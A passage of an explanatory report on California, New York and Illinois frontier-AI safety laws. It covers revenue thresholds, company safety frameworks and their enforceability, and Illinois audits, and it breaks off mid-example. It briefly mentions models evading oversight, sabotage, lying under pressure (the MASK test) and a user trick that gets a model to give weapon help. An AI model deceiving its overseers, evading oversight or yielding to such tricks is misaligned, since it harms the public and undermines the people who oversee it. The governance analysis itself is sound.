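| OpenAI | Very likely, but it publishes no figure | Yes, more than $10 billion | Large frontier developer |
| Anthropic | Probably, though most of its 2026 models are below | Yes, several billion dollars | Large frontier developer |
| Google DeepMind | Very likely, but it publishes no figure | Yes, through its parent Alphabet | Large frontier developer |
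| xAI | Yes, by Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3 | Yes, through its parent SpaceX | Large frontier developer |
| Meta | Likely but unconfirmed; Llama 3.1 was well below | Yes, about $200 billion | Probably a large frontier developer |
| Microsoft | Uncertain for its own models | Yes | Large if it has started one qualifying run |
| Amazon | Uncertain for its own models | Yes | Large if it has started one qualifying run |
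| Safe Superintelligence | Unknown | Almost certainly not | Frontier developer at most |
| Alibaba | Unknown for its newest models | Yes, more than $100 billion | Large if it has started one qualifying run and the state can reach it |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 was far below; newer models uncertain | Uncertain | Probably not a frontier developer |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 was far below; newer models uncertain | Uncertain | Probably not a frontier developer |
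| A large research university | Almost certainly not | Often | Not a frontier developer |
| A bank using Claude | No | Often | Not a frontier developer |

The largest technology companies easily pass the revenue test. Microsoft or Amazon would therefore become a large frontier developer on the first day of a training run intended to exceed the compute threshold. Both also sell access to other developers' models, but that doesn't make them frontier developers. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. Even if that stake amounted to control, it would only combine the two companies' revenue for the test, and Microsoft would still have to train a qualifying model of its own to be covered.

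xAI shows how much an affiliate can matter. SpaceX acquired it in February 2026, so a rocket and satellite business now puts it far over the revenue line. Elon Musk arguably controlled both companies before the deal, in which case they were already affiliates.

Ownership is also the main uncertainty about revenue at the Chinese startups. Alibaba reported in 2024 that it held about 36% of Moonshot, though later funding has probably reduced that stake. If the stake gave Alibaba control, Moonshot would easily pass the revenue test. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also controls the hedge fund High-Flyer, so the fund's revenue would count toward DeepSeek's total. For either startup, revenue matters only if it trains a model above the computing threshold.

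Safe Superintelligence is the clearest example of a highly valued laboratory with little revenue. Investors valued it at $32 billion in April 2025, when it had no product, and it has said it won't release one before it has built a safe superintelligence. If it trained a frontier model and kept to that plan, it would fall in the basic tier and wouldn't have to publish even a transparency report.

New York exempts accredited colleges in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that California's SB 53 has no such exemption. A private California university with several billion dollars in revenue could in principle be a large frontier developer under that law. This is unlikely to come up soon because a qualifying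 training run costs roughly $140 million.

### How far each state's law reaches

New York's act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, a condition that is easy to meet. A chatbot that New Yorkers can use over the internet is deployed there in part. A model that a company trains in Texas and never releases could still be operating in New York if employees in a Manhattan office use it. To stay outside the act, a developer would have to prevent both the state's residents and its own New York staff from using the model, and few would give up that market to avoid writing a framework.

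California's act has no such clause. Courts generally presume that a state law doesn't govern conduct entirely outside the state, but that presumption hardly matters for companies with headquarters or customers in California. Illinois uses nearly the same "in whole or in part" wording as New York, but applies it only to its disclosure statement.

The territorial test works least well for foreign developers of open-weight models. Suppose a laboratory in Beijing trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and posts the weights online, and a New York firm downloads them and runs the model on its own servers. The model is operating in New York, so the act applies to it. But the duties fall on the laboratory, which may have no office, staff or bank account in the United States. A state court can usually hear a case against a foreign company only if the company has deliberately done business in the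 state, and posting a file that anyone can download may not be enough. Even if the attorney general won, collecting the penalty in China would be difficult. The New York firm has no duties under the act because it didn't train the model.

A foreign developer that sells subscriptions or cloud services to Americans is easier to reach than one that only publishes weights. Alibaba, for example, is more exposed because it has run data centers in the United States. An attorney general might also argue that uploading weights to Hugging Face, which has its headquarters in New York City, counts as doing business there. No court has tested that argument under this law.

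### Disclosure statements and the public lists

From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement contains:

- the company's name and every name it does business under;
- the addresses of its headquarters and of each office in the state;
- its main owners;
- three people whom officials can contact.

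A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more, and everyone who did in the past five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more, so most will have no one to list. New York requires renewal every two years and Illinois every year, or sooner if something material changes.

Large developers also pay the program's administrative costs, which each state divides among them "pro rata" without specifying the basis for the shares. If New York's office cost $6 million a year and eight companies filed, equal shares would be $750,000 each, while shares based on revenue would put nearly the whole bill on the largest technology companies.

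The New York act and the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text both require the state to publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed. These lists will be the first official records of which companies the laws cover. Outsiders who can't check a company's computing figures will be able to see whether it is listed, but an unlisted company may be below a threshold or may not have filed. The ownership details could help officials identify affiliates, but only for companies that have already identified themselves as large.

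After a hearing, a company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, in addition to the fees it owes. A full year of penalties totals $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company in this tier.

This penalty probably applies only to large frontier developers, because it is for lacking a disclosure that the section requires only from them. Its wording is broader, however, covering "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a term that neither state defines. Read literally, that might include the New York firm running the Beijing laboratory's model.

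### How the revenue line got to $500 million

The revenue test was a late addition to SB 53. As of early July 2025, the bill covered any developer that had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its income. Bennett (2025), in *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)*, cited the advice of the governor's working group that the amount of computing works best as an easy first filter for companies that may deserve more scrutiny. Wiener agreed to also require annual revenue of more than $100 million, to avoid burdening startups.

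The amendment took its revenue figure from a proposal for a transparency law that Anthropic had just published. The proposal suggested covering companies with revenue on the order of $100 million, or with spending on research or equipment on the order of $1 billion a year. The amendment left out the spending test, which would have covered a laboratory that spent that much but had no sales.

By September the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* lists the increase among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. It gives no calculation for the figure, which looks negotiated.

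The same round of amendments created the two tiers, so the change added duties for some companies and reduced them for others. Under the July plan, a company with $50 million in revenue would have had no duties, and one with $300 million would have had all of them. Under the final law, both have only the basic duties, so the companies that benefited most were those with revenue between $100 million and $500 million.

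New York's original RAISE Act had no revenue test. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. A laboratory like Safe Superintelligence could have been covered without selling anything. The 2026 amendment replaced the spending thresholds with California's revenue threshold, and Illinois then adopted the same figure.

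### Who can change the thresholds

No state agency can change the $500 million threshold on its own. None of the laws adjusts it for inflation, so it will slowly fall in real terms.

California came closest to giving an official that power. Under the July 2025 version of SB 53, the attorney general could have redefined "large developer" by regulation each year, but only to cover well-resourced companies at the frontier. If smaller or less advanced developers turned out to be dangerous, the attorney general would have had to ask the legislature for a new law. Under the final act, the Department of Technology only makes yearly recommendations, and it too must consider whether the definition of a large frontier developer still identifies "well-resourced" companies. According to the Assembly committee, the department may propose criteria other than computing and revenue, such as a model's capabilities.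 It must also align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as that fits the law's purposes.

New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to implement the act. A rule could probably settle what control means or how to count sales through a cloud store, but it could not lower the $500 million threshold, because that number is in the statute. From 2028, the office's annual report must include any updates to the law that it recommends. The Illinois agency must also recommend any updates it thinks are needed, in annual reports that begin by January 1, 2029. Cities in California and Illinois can't set lower thresholds of their own, because both states bar local regulation of this kind.

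The European Union is more flexible because the European Commission can amend the AI Act's computing thresholds itself, as the Center for Data Innovation points out. The Center warns that the legal definitions may diverge further, and it wants Congress to have a federal agency develop a capability-based definition in consultation with industry. Ziosi and colleagues count which companies to cover among the choices California still faces in carrying out its law.

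### Regulating companies instead of models

Some scholars think the laws should base coverage on the company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year or plans to in the current year. A covered company would be responsible for all its risky activities, whichever model they involved.

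They argue, in part, that models change too quickly to make a good legal target and that some dangers don't belong to any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also own one model that is a skilled autonomous agent but knows little about pathogens, and a weaker model that knows a lot about them. The two could be dangerous together even if neither looks alarming alone.

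Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking than like drugs, because a model's safety depends on continuing work by the company that runs it. Regulators supervise banks because a safe financial product can suddenly become risky if the bank behind it fails. They can approve drugs one at a time because a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

Regulating the company would also avoid arguments about what counts as a new model. The state laws' transparency reports depend on that definition, and developers now update models constantly. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have companies report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in any of their systems, and disclose more before especially risky decisions.

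The state laws are a compromise between model-based and company-based regulation. A company with one qualifying model is covered, and its framework must then address company-wide matters such as internal governance and the security of unreleased weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this kind of hybrid a sensible intermediate step. But the state frameworks have to address only catastrophic risks from frontier models. This leaves out the theft of a training method and any model below the threshold, both of which a purely company-based law could cover.

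Their trigger also differs from the states' because it measures spending, which reflects what a company is building more closely than revenue does. A laboratory that spends $3 billion a year on AI and has $50 million in sales would be fully covered under their proposal but is in the basic tier under the state laws. A retailer with $50 billion in sales that spends $200 million on AI and trains one model slightly above the threshold would not be covered by their proposal but is a large frontier developer under the state laws. Because their trigger includes planned spending, it would also cover a fast-growing company sooner than a test based on last year's revenue.

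The main weakness of a revenue test is that sales have little to do with danger. A company may earn nothing from its most dangerous model because it has decided not to release it. Governor Newsom made a related point when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialized models could be as dangerous as the large ones or more so.

For now, the revenue test mainly benefits well-funded laboratories that haven't started selling much. A company that can pay $140 million for a training run can afford to write a safety framework, so the computing threshold already spares nearly every small business. Defenders of the revenue test can argue that it identifies the companies that can afford compliance staff, while the computing threshold roughly measures danger. This argument is reasonable in principle but weak at current training prices.

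The revenue test may become more useful as computing gets cheaper. If the price fell by 30% a year, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $24 million after five years, which many startups could afford. The test would then keep them out of the upper tier without any change to the law.

Revenue is also easier to check than spending. It appears in audited accounts and tax returns, while companies could argue about which salaries and chips count as AI research. A company might also spread its spending across several subsidiaries to stay under the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that with so few companies at the frontier, such maneuvers would be obvious. The affiliate rule in the state laws does this for revenue and could pool spending just as easily.

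A more difficult objection applies to both spending and revenue thresholds. If dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, a law aimed at the biggest developers will miss many of the companies that matter. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They think the largest developers would still need special attention because new dangers are likely to appear there first, and they favor heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure against misuse of smaller developers' models.

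The gap that leaves out rich laboratories without sales is easier to close. A legislature could define a large frontier developer as one with either $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI spending, much as Anthropic suggested in 2025. That would add only a few companies, all of which could afford to comply.

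## How a company's own safety framework becomes a legal duty

Every large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The legislatures chose the topics it must cover, but each company writes the rules. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own rules. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own safety policy mainly risked embarrassment. The law firm Davis Polk points out that California's act is more than a disclosure law because a company must follow whatever practices it describes.

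### What a framework must cover

The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text lists the same ten topics as California and New York, so one document can serve all three states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws as a de facto national standard. Apart from the later start and the audit in Illinois, the main difference is that New York's new office can impose extra reporting or publication requirements, according to Morrison Foerster, so it may eventually require more detail than the act does.

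The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, but none of the laws specifies how good the approach has to be. For example, a company must define thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but it decides where to set them and which safeguards a model above them needs. According to Ziosi and colleagues, California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be.

Most large developers already had a safety policy to build on. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with published policies in December 2025. *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, lists the versions in place shortly before California's law took effect. OpenAI's dated from April 2025, Anthropic's from May, Meta's from July, xAI's from August and Google DeepMind's from September.

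Several companies then wrote or revised documents as the legal duties arrived:

- Anthropic announced a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. It also keeps a voluntary policy, now in version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).
- OpenAI published OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 and kept its older Preparedness Framework.
- Google revised its only framework in April 2026, as Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).
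- xAI published a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework to comply with California's law, according to Longterm Wiki's *xAI*.

The table compares the first three companies' documents on the ten topics. In the Anthropic column, "voluntary" marks items from the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the rest come from the compliance framework.

| Topic | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
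| National, international and industry standards | Voluntary: security levels from the think tank RAND, as recommendations to the industry | Draws on ISO 42001 and the US government's AI Risk Management Framework | Uses RAND's security levels |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Tiers for each kind of risk | Three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control | "Critical" levels for severe harm and lower "tracked" levels for some risks |
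| Safeguards | Voluntary: filters and access controls for chemical and biological risks | Measures suited to the model and its release | Safety training, monitoring, user checks and others |
| Review before release or extensive internal use | Voluntary: risk reports explain decisions to proceed | Written justification for accepting the remaining risk | An internal body must accept the remaining risk |
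| Outside assessors | Voluntary: review of some risk reports | "May" seek outside input | Involves outside experts "as needed" |
| Updates | Voluntary: public log of changes | Yearly assessment and public log | Yearly review, or sooner if adequacy is in doubt |
| Security of unreleased weights | Covered | Encryption, monitoring and approval by several people | A recommended security level for each critical threshold |
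| Critical safety incidents | Covered | A dedicated response plan | Monitoring and incident response after release |
| Internal governance | Voluntary: a named officer and an anonymous reporting channel | A safety advisory group and board oversight | Reviews and escalation, with no named decision-maker |
| Risk from internal use | Sabotage and loss of control | Some cases, where a model might evade oversight | High-risk internal uses |

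The new documents cover more than the old ones. OpenAI's adds tiers for loss of control and an exploratory category for harmful manipulation, such as election interference. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to address manipulation, but the state laws don't. OpenAI wrote its document to satisfy both the code and the state laws, so it is hard to tell how much of the extra detail comes from the state laws.

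A framework can cover more topics without adding much detail. Google's latest revision added a governance section of only one paragraph. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a staff member at the research organization GovAI, notes that the section omits who can block a release and what happens when internal teams disagree. If that paragraph satisfies the law, the law requires very little on governance.

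OpenAI's framework also seems narrower than the statutes on internal use. All three laws require a framework to address catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI applies its process to internal models only in some cases, and only for that risk. The process might not cover a model that gave an employee expert help with a pathogen without evading oversight.

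xAI has preferred numbers. Its August 2025 policy accepted a model for release if it was dishonest in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Anyone with access to the model can check that rule, but a model that lies 49% of the time passes. A precise promise can still be a weak one.

### Separate frameworks for the law

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a safety framework separate from the document they use for legal compliance. When it announced its compliance framework, Anthropic wrote that the Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy", setting out what it thinks best practice should be even where the law requires less. OpenAI (2026) similarly describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. Google has only one document, so all of it presumably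 has to serve as the legally required framework.

A company's legally required and voluntary safety documents can cover different models. OpenAI's legal framework applies to models that meet the California or EU definition, while its Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on a legal computing threshold. Anthropic's voluntary risk reports cover all the models it has released to the public. That matters because most of Anthropic's 2026 models are below the computing threshold.

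A company that publishes both a legally required framework and a separate voluntary policy presumably intends only the framework to be enforceable, but the statutes don't clearly limit enforcement to it. They define a frontier AI framework as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a voluntary policy also fits that definition. An attorney general could argue that the company must comply with both documents. The company would reply that the law requires "a" framework and that it has clearly labeled which document that is. The company's reading is probably better, since the attorney general's would punish firms for publishing more than the minimum. But none of the three laws provides for a company to designate one document and exclude another.

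The GovAI post argues that the separation was unnecessary and tentatively welcomes Google's decision to avoid it. There is a reasonable case for two documents, because a company can try an ambitious idea in a voluntary policy without risking a lawsuit if the idea fails. The drawback is that courts may be unable to enforce the policy the public knows best.

### A promise, a breach and softer wording

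Suppose a company's framework includes the commitment "We will not deploy a model above threshold X without safeguard Y." A model is above threshold X if it helps untrained volunteers complete 60% of the steps in a simulated weapons task. Safeguard Y is a filter that blocks at least 99% of dangerous requests in a specified test. In February 2027, a new model helps volunteers complete 70% of the steps, and the filter blocks only 97% of the requests. The company releases the model on March 1 anyway.

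The company has broken its framework and therefore the law, even if nobody ever misuses the model. The attorney general would need to prove the two test results and the release, but not harm. Arguing that 97% is nearly as safe as 99% wouldn't help, because the company itself chose the figure. Publishing a statement that it had followed its framework could be a separate violation.

Small changes to the facts can remove the breach. A trial with twenty expert testers would be allowed if the framework uses "deploy" in the statutes' sense, which excludes outside evaluation. Letting the company's own engineers use the model isn't deployment either, so restricting that would require a separate promise about internal use. If the company never ran the weapons test, nobody would know whether the model was above the threshold, so the promise not to deploy has little force unless the framework also includes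 a promise to test.

The company could also have worded the sentence differently from the start. The table shows the result under five wordings for the same release, with a filter that blocks 97%.

| Wording in the framework | Is the March 1 release a breach? |
|---|---|
| "We will not deploy a model above X without Y." | Yes |
| "We will not deploy a model above X unless we judge the remaining risk acceptable." | Only if the company made no genuine judgment |
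| "We will apply Y or other safeguards we consider adequate." | Only if it never considered whether the other safeguards were adequate |
| "We aim to have Y in place before deploying a model above X." | Probably not, if it made a real effort |
| "We recommend that all developers use Y above X." | No |

The current frameworks contain much of the softer language. Under OpenAI's firmly worded rule, a model whose risks exceed acceptable levels "is not deployed unless" further measures reduce them enough. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable through a "holistic judgment" of the evidence. A court could enforce the rule if OpenAI released a model it had itself judged too risky, but would have much more trouble doing so if OpenAI had judged the risks acceptable on thin evidence.

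In its safety framework, Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each critical threshold, but also allows a model to proceed if "we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". One ground for that assessment is that other companies protect similar models no better. Google can also decide that the benefits of releasing a model's weights openly outweigh the risks. So Google could give a model that reaches the critical level for cyberattacks less protection than the framework recommends and still comply with it.

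Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's voluntary policy explicitly separates firm commitments, which the company will keep whatever its rivals do, from recommendations for the whole industry. In the previous version, Anthropic had committed to some of these recommendations on its own. The policy also refers to a roadmap of goals that are not "hard commitments". A company could sort the contents of a framework required by law in the same way, and only the firm commitments would be easy to enforce.

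Even loosely worded frameworks contain some duties that a court can check. OpenAI's framework commits the company to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable. Google's requires an internal body to approve the remaining risk before an external release, normally with a written safety argument if the model has reached a critical threshold. If either company released a covered model first and wrote the document a month later, the dates would show the breach. These procedural promises are probably the most enforceable parts of the current frameworks, though they don't guarantee that the company's decision is sound.

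Disagreements over wording have already begun. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating California's law by releasing a coding model. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) it was confident that it had complied.

### The right to revise

A large developer can change its framework at any time without permission, even to weaken it. It only has to publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days. None of the laws defines "material" or sets a standard for the justification.

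The company in the example could have changed its framework before the release. Suppose that on February 20 it replaces the 99% filter with identity checks on new customers, releases the model with those checks on March 1, and publishes the new framework with its reasons for the change on March 22, the last day allowed. This appears to be lawful, even though the old promise stays on the company's website for three weeks after the company stops following it. During those weeks the company couldn't truthfully claim to be following the published version, and its report on the new model would have to summarize the steps it had taken under the framework.

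If the company instead made the change on March 5, the release on March 1 would still be a breach, because the laws don't let a company revise a framework retroactively. An investigator would therefore want to know when the change took effect, which depends on the company's procedure. At OpenAI, the legal department oversees updates, and material ones go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "for oversight", which may or may not mean that the committee has to approve them.

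The justification could be short. For example, the company might write that competitors already sell equally capable models without such a filter. That would count as a justification even if readers found it unconvincing. The main legal constraint is that it can't be materially false or misleading.

Anthropic's voluntary policy, which went through five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026, gives an idea of what revisions may look like. Anthropic (2026) explains many of the changes in a sentence or two. In May, for example, the company revised a threshold for chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". A year earlier, it had amended a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, and called the revision minor. If the same change were made to a legally required framework, an attorney general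 could well call it material, because it would shorten the list of people the safeguards had to stop. Before the law took effect, Bloomberg Government's *Companies Puzzle Over California AI Safety Rules* (2025) reported that companies thought they might struggle to decide which changes to flag.

Still, the revision rule prevents a company from dropping a promise without telling anyone. The company has to disclose the change publicly and explain it, and journalists and rivals can compare the two versions. Anthropic gave this as a reason for supporting California's law, arguing that developers could no longer quietly abandon their commitments as models improve or competition grows.

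### Transparency reports

The framework describes what a company does in general, while a transparency report covers one model and is due by the time that model is released. The report's seven basic items are the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and report what else it did to follow its framework for that model. Illinois requires these summaries in a machine-readable format.

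A system card that contains the required items counts as the transparency report. Companies already publish system cards with major models, describing what a model can do, how they tested it and which safeguards they added. The duty therefore adds little work for a company with detailed system cards, but the company can't skip the card when it is in a hurry.

Officials do not review the report before the model is released, and the developer can publish both at the same time. Outsiders who spot a weak test can complain only once the model is available, and they see only summaries of the assessments.

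An updated model needs a new report only if the developer has "substantially modified" it, and the framework must describe how the company decides this. Google DeepMind applies a two-part test. The new version must have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better, and Google must also believe that the improvement could undermine its reasons for considering the model safe. Under this test, a version that was much better at chemistry would not need a new report if Google remained confident in its safeguards. A court might not accept a company's definition if it strayed too far from the ordinary meaning of "substantially modified". Within that limit, each company has considerable influence over how often it must report.

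### Summaries of risk from internal use

Companies never release some of their most capable models, and release others only after months of internal use. Large developers send the state quarterly summaries of the risks from this internal use, though California and Illinois let a developer propose another reasonable schedule.

Illinois exempts these confidential summaries from its freedom of information law and lets only officials who need the information see them. Companies therefore have less reason to leave out alarming results, but outside experts can't point out mistakes, and the state agencies may not have enough specialists to find them.

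The requirement to summarize "any assessment" a company has made also leaves a gap, since a company that makes few assessments has little to send. Its framework largely determines how many it makes. If the framework calls for a review of each new internal model, skipping one is a breach, but if it calls for reviews only of "high-risk" internal uses, the company decides which uses qualify.

Anthropic voluntarily publishes some of this information in risk reports every three to six months. The reports cover internal models that it thinks pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Williams and Freund note that the reports' content looks broadly consistent with what California expects in the confidential summaries.

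### What companies may black out

A developer can redact a published framework or transparency report where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Some redactions are easy to defend. Publishing the exact requests that a weapons filter misses would help the people the filter is meant to stop. Other redactions would make a promise impossible to check. If the company in the example blacked out the 99% figure, readers would know that it had a standard for its filter but not whether the filter met it. The company first decides what to remove, and no agency has to approve that decision. An attorney general who sued could seek the unredacted version, and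 in Illinois the auditor will have access to it.

### False statements and honest mistakes

The ban on materially false or misleading statements can apply to statements outside the documents the law requires, such as those in a blog post, an interview or a voluntary safety policy. If a company's voluntary policy said that a filter protected all its frontier models when the company had switched it off for one, that statement could be illegal even if the policy isn't binding.

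The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If a company runs careful tests and reports that its model can't help a novice make a weapon, it probably hasn't broken the law if a user finds a trick six months later that gets the model to do so. But if the company's own safety staff had reported the trick a week before the statement, the company could hardly call the statement reasonable.

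This exception doesn't cover breaches of the framework itself. If an engineer mistakenly believed the filter was running on the day of the release, the company might escape liability for saying it was, but it would still have breached its framework by deploying the model without the promised safeguard.

### Do enforceable promises reward vagueness?

A company that promises a filter with a 99% success rate can lose a lawsuit if the filter achieves only 97%, but it is very unlikely to lose one over a promise of "appropriate safeguards". Critics can therefore argue that making frameworks enforceable gives every company's lawyers a reason to remove the numbers. Privacy policies are a discouraging precedent. The US Federal Trade Commission has long treated a broken privacy promise as a deceptive practice, and many companies have responded with policies that reserve broad rights and promise little.

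Enforcement may also affect how companies apply the thresholds they do set. Anthropic made a version of this argument when it rewrote its voluntary policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain that under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. A legal penalty would strengthen that incentive. Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold also often involves judgment. Anthropic wrote the same month that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

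The evidence so far is mixed. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It also found that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds or a clear account of who decides. The laws may not have caused this vagueness, because hedging was common when the frameworks were voluntary. For example, a footnote in Anthropic's earlier policy allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors didn't match them.

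Defenders of the laws can reply that a promise a court can enforce, even a vague one, is better than a precise promise that a company can drop without notice. The laws also set a minimum, since a large developer can face a penalty for failing to publish a compliant document. A framework that promised only to "consider thresholds as appropriate" would hardly describe how the company defines its thresholds. A company that wants to keep the trust of customers and staff also has reasons to be specific apart from legal enforcement.

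The critics seem to be right about promises to reach a particular level of safety, which a careful lawyer will always want to soften. Their argument is weaker for procedures such as running a test before release, recording who approved it and reviewing the framework every year. A company can describe these precisely at little risk because it controls whether they happen. But precision helps only if somebody checks compliance, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to do so.

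Legislators could reduce the incentive to be vague without choosing the safeguards themselves. They could require each framework to include at least one measurable threshold for every listed kind of catastrophic risk, the test the company uses to measure it, and the job title of the person who can stop a release. A company could still set its thresholds too high, but readers could see them and compare them with competitors'. New York's office might be able to require some of this under its power to add publication requirements.

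## What a legally required audit checks

Starting in 2028, the Illinois act requires each large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met the act's requirements on frameworks and transparency, which include following its own framework. California and New York do not require such an audit.

People also use the word "audit" for several other kinds of check. The table shows how each would apply to a framework in which a developer promises a filter that blocks 99% of dangerous requests.

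| Check | Who carries it out | What they do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The company or an outside testing group | Send the filter dangerous requests and count how many get through | A measurement, such as 97% |
| Audit | An independent firm | Compare the promise with the test records and the release date | A finding on whether the company kept its promise |
| Certification | A certification body | Compare the company's procedures with a published standard, such as ISO 42001 | A certificate to show customers |
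| Government inspection | Officials with legal powers | Demand records or enter the premises | An order, a penalty or permission to continue |

Illinois requires an audit but not an outside evaluation, though the two overlap in practice. An auditor might rerun a test to check a company's figure, and if the company promised an outside evaluation in its framework, the auditor has to find out whether it took place.

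### The start date and the choice of auditor

The audit duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The act requires the developer to "annually retain" an auditor but sets no deadline for completing the audit. A developer that signed a contract with an auditor in December 2028 could argue that it had met its duty for that year, even if the report arrived the following summer.

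The act doesn't specify what period an audit covers either. The first auditors may have little to examine, because the Illinois duties to have a framework and to audit it start on the same day.

The company chooses the auditor, and the state doesn't have to approve it. According to the Illinois General Assembly's enrolled act, the auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm with no such experts on staff could qualify if it had previously hired them as contractors. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The company may pay the auditor, but whether or how much it pays can't depend on the result.

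The act doesn't define "financial interest". In accounting, the term usually means an investment, such as shares or a loan. Fees for other work probably don't count, so a firm could earn $1 million from auditing a developer and $10 million from advising it. Since 2002, federal law has barred accountants from selling most kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit. Illinois instead requires the audit report to describe how the auditor manages conflicts of interest and to list any that its staff have.

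This could matter soon, because the largest accounting firms already do business with AI developers. PwC became a reseller of OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise in 2024, and Deloitte announced in 2025 that it would give Anthropic's Claude to more than 470,000 employees. Neither arrangement is obviously a financial interest in the accounting sense, but each would make it awkward for the firm to issue an unfavorable audit report on that developer.

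### What the auditor can examine

The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the act. The company can require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking.

Those limits make sense for weapons test results or the details of how a company protects its weights, but they could also interfere with the audit. The act requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". In accounting, those standards require a written record detailed enough for another experienced auditor to follow the work, which an auditor can't keep without taking notes. The likely compromise is for the auditor to keep its notes on the company's own computers.

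Test logs, emails and meeting minutes are plainly "materials", but it is less clear whether the models themselves are. An auditor who wanted to question a model, or interview the engineer who approved its release, would have to argue that the audit was impossible otherwise.

The audit covers only one section of the act, although Cooley describes it as an audit of compliance with the whole law. That section includes the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries of internal risk and the ban on false statements. It doesn't include the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, the disclosure statement or the whistleblower rules. An auditor could still examine how a company handled an incident, because the company has to describe its process for handling incidents in the framework and follow it.

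The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for better compliance;
- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority;
- the audit's methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed;
- the people who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest;
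- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the act doesn't define "internal controls". In ordinary business use, they are procedures that prevent or catch mistakes. Suppose two companies each test every model before release, as they promised. One relies on an engineer to remember, while the other uses release software that blocks publication until someone uploads the test results. Their compliance records are identical, but the first company could break its promise if that engineer left. The assessment of controls may be the most useful part of the audit report because it can reveal such a weakness before it leads to a breach.

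"Substantially" and "material" are also undefined. The Illinois General Assembly's text of May 11, 2026, would have required the auditor to report "any identified instances of noncompliance". Under the final wording, the auditor must decide which lapses are small enough to leave out.

### A weak framework followed and a strong one broken

The auditor decides whether the company met its legal duties, not whether its models are safe. Two hypothetical companies show how much these questions can differ.

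The first company promises to run one weapons test on each new model. It sets its danger threshold so high that only a model able to design a new pathogen unaided would reach it. In 2028 it releases six models and tests each one on time. One of them can guide untrained volunteers through most of the steps for making a known pathogen, but that is below the threshold, so the company releases it without extra safeguards, and the auditor finds full compliance.

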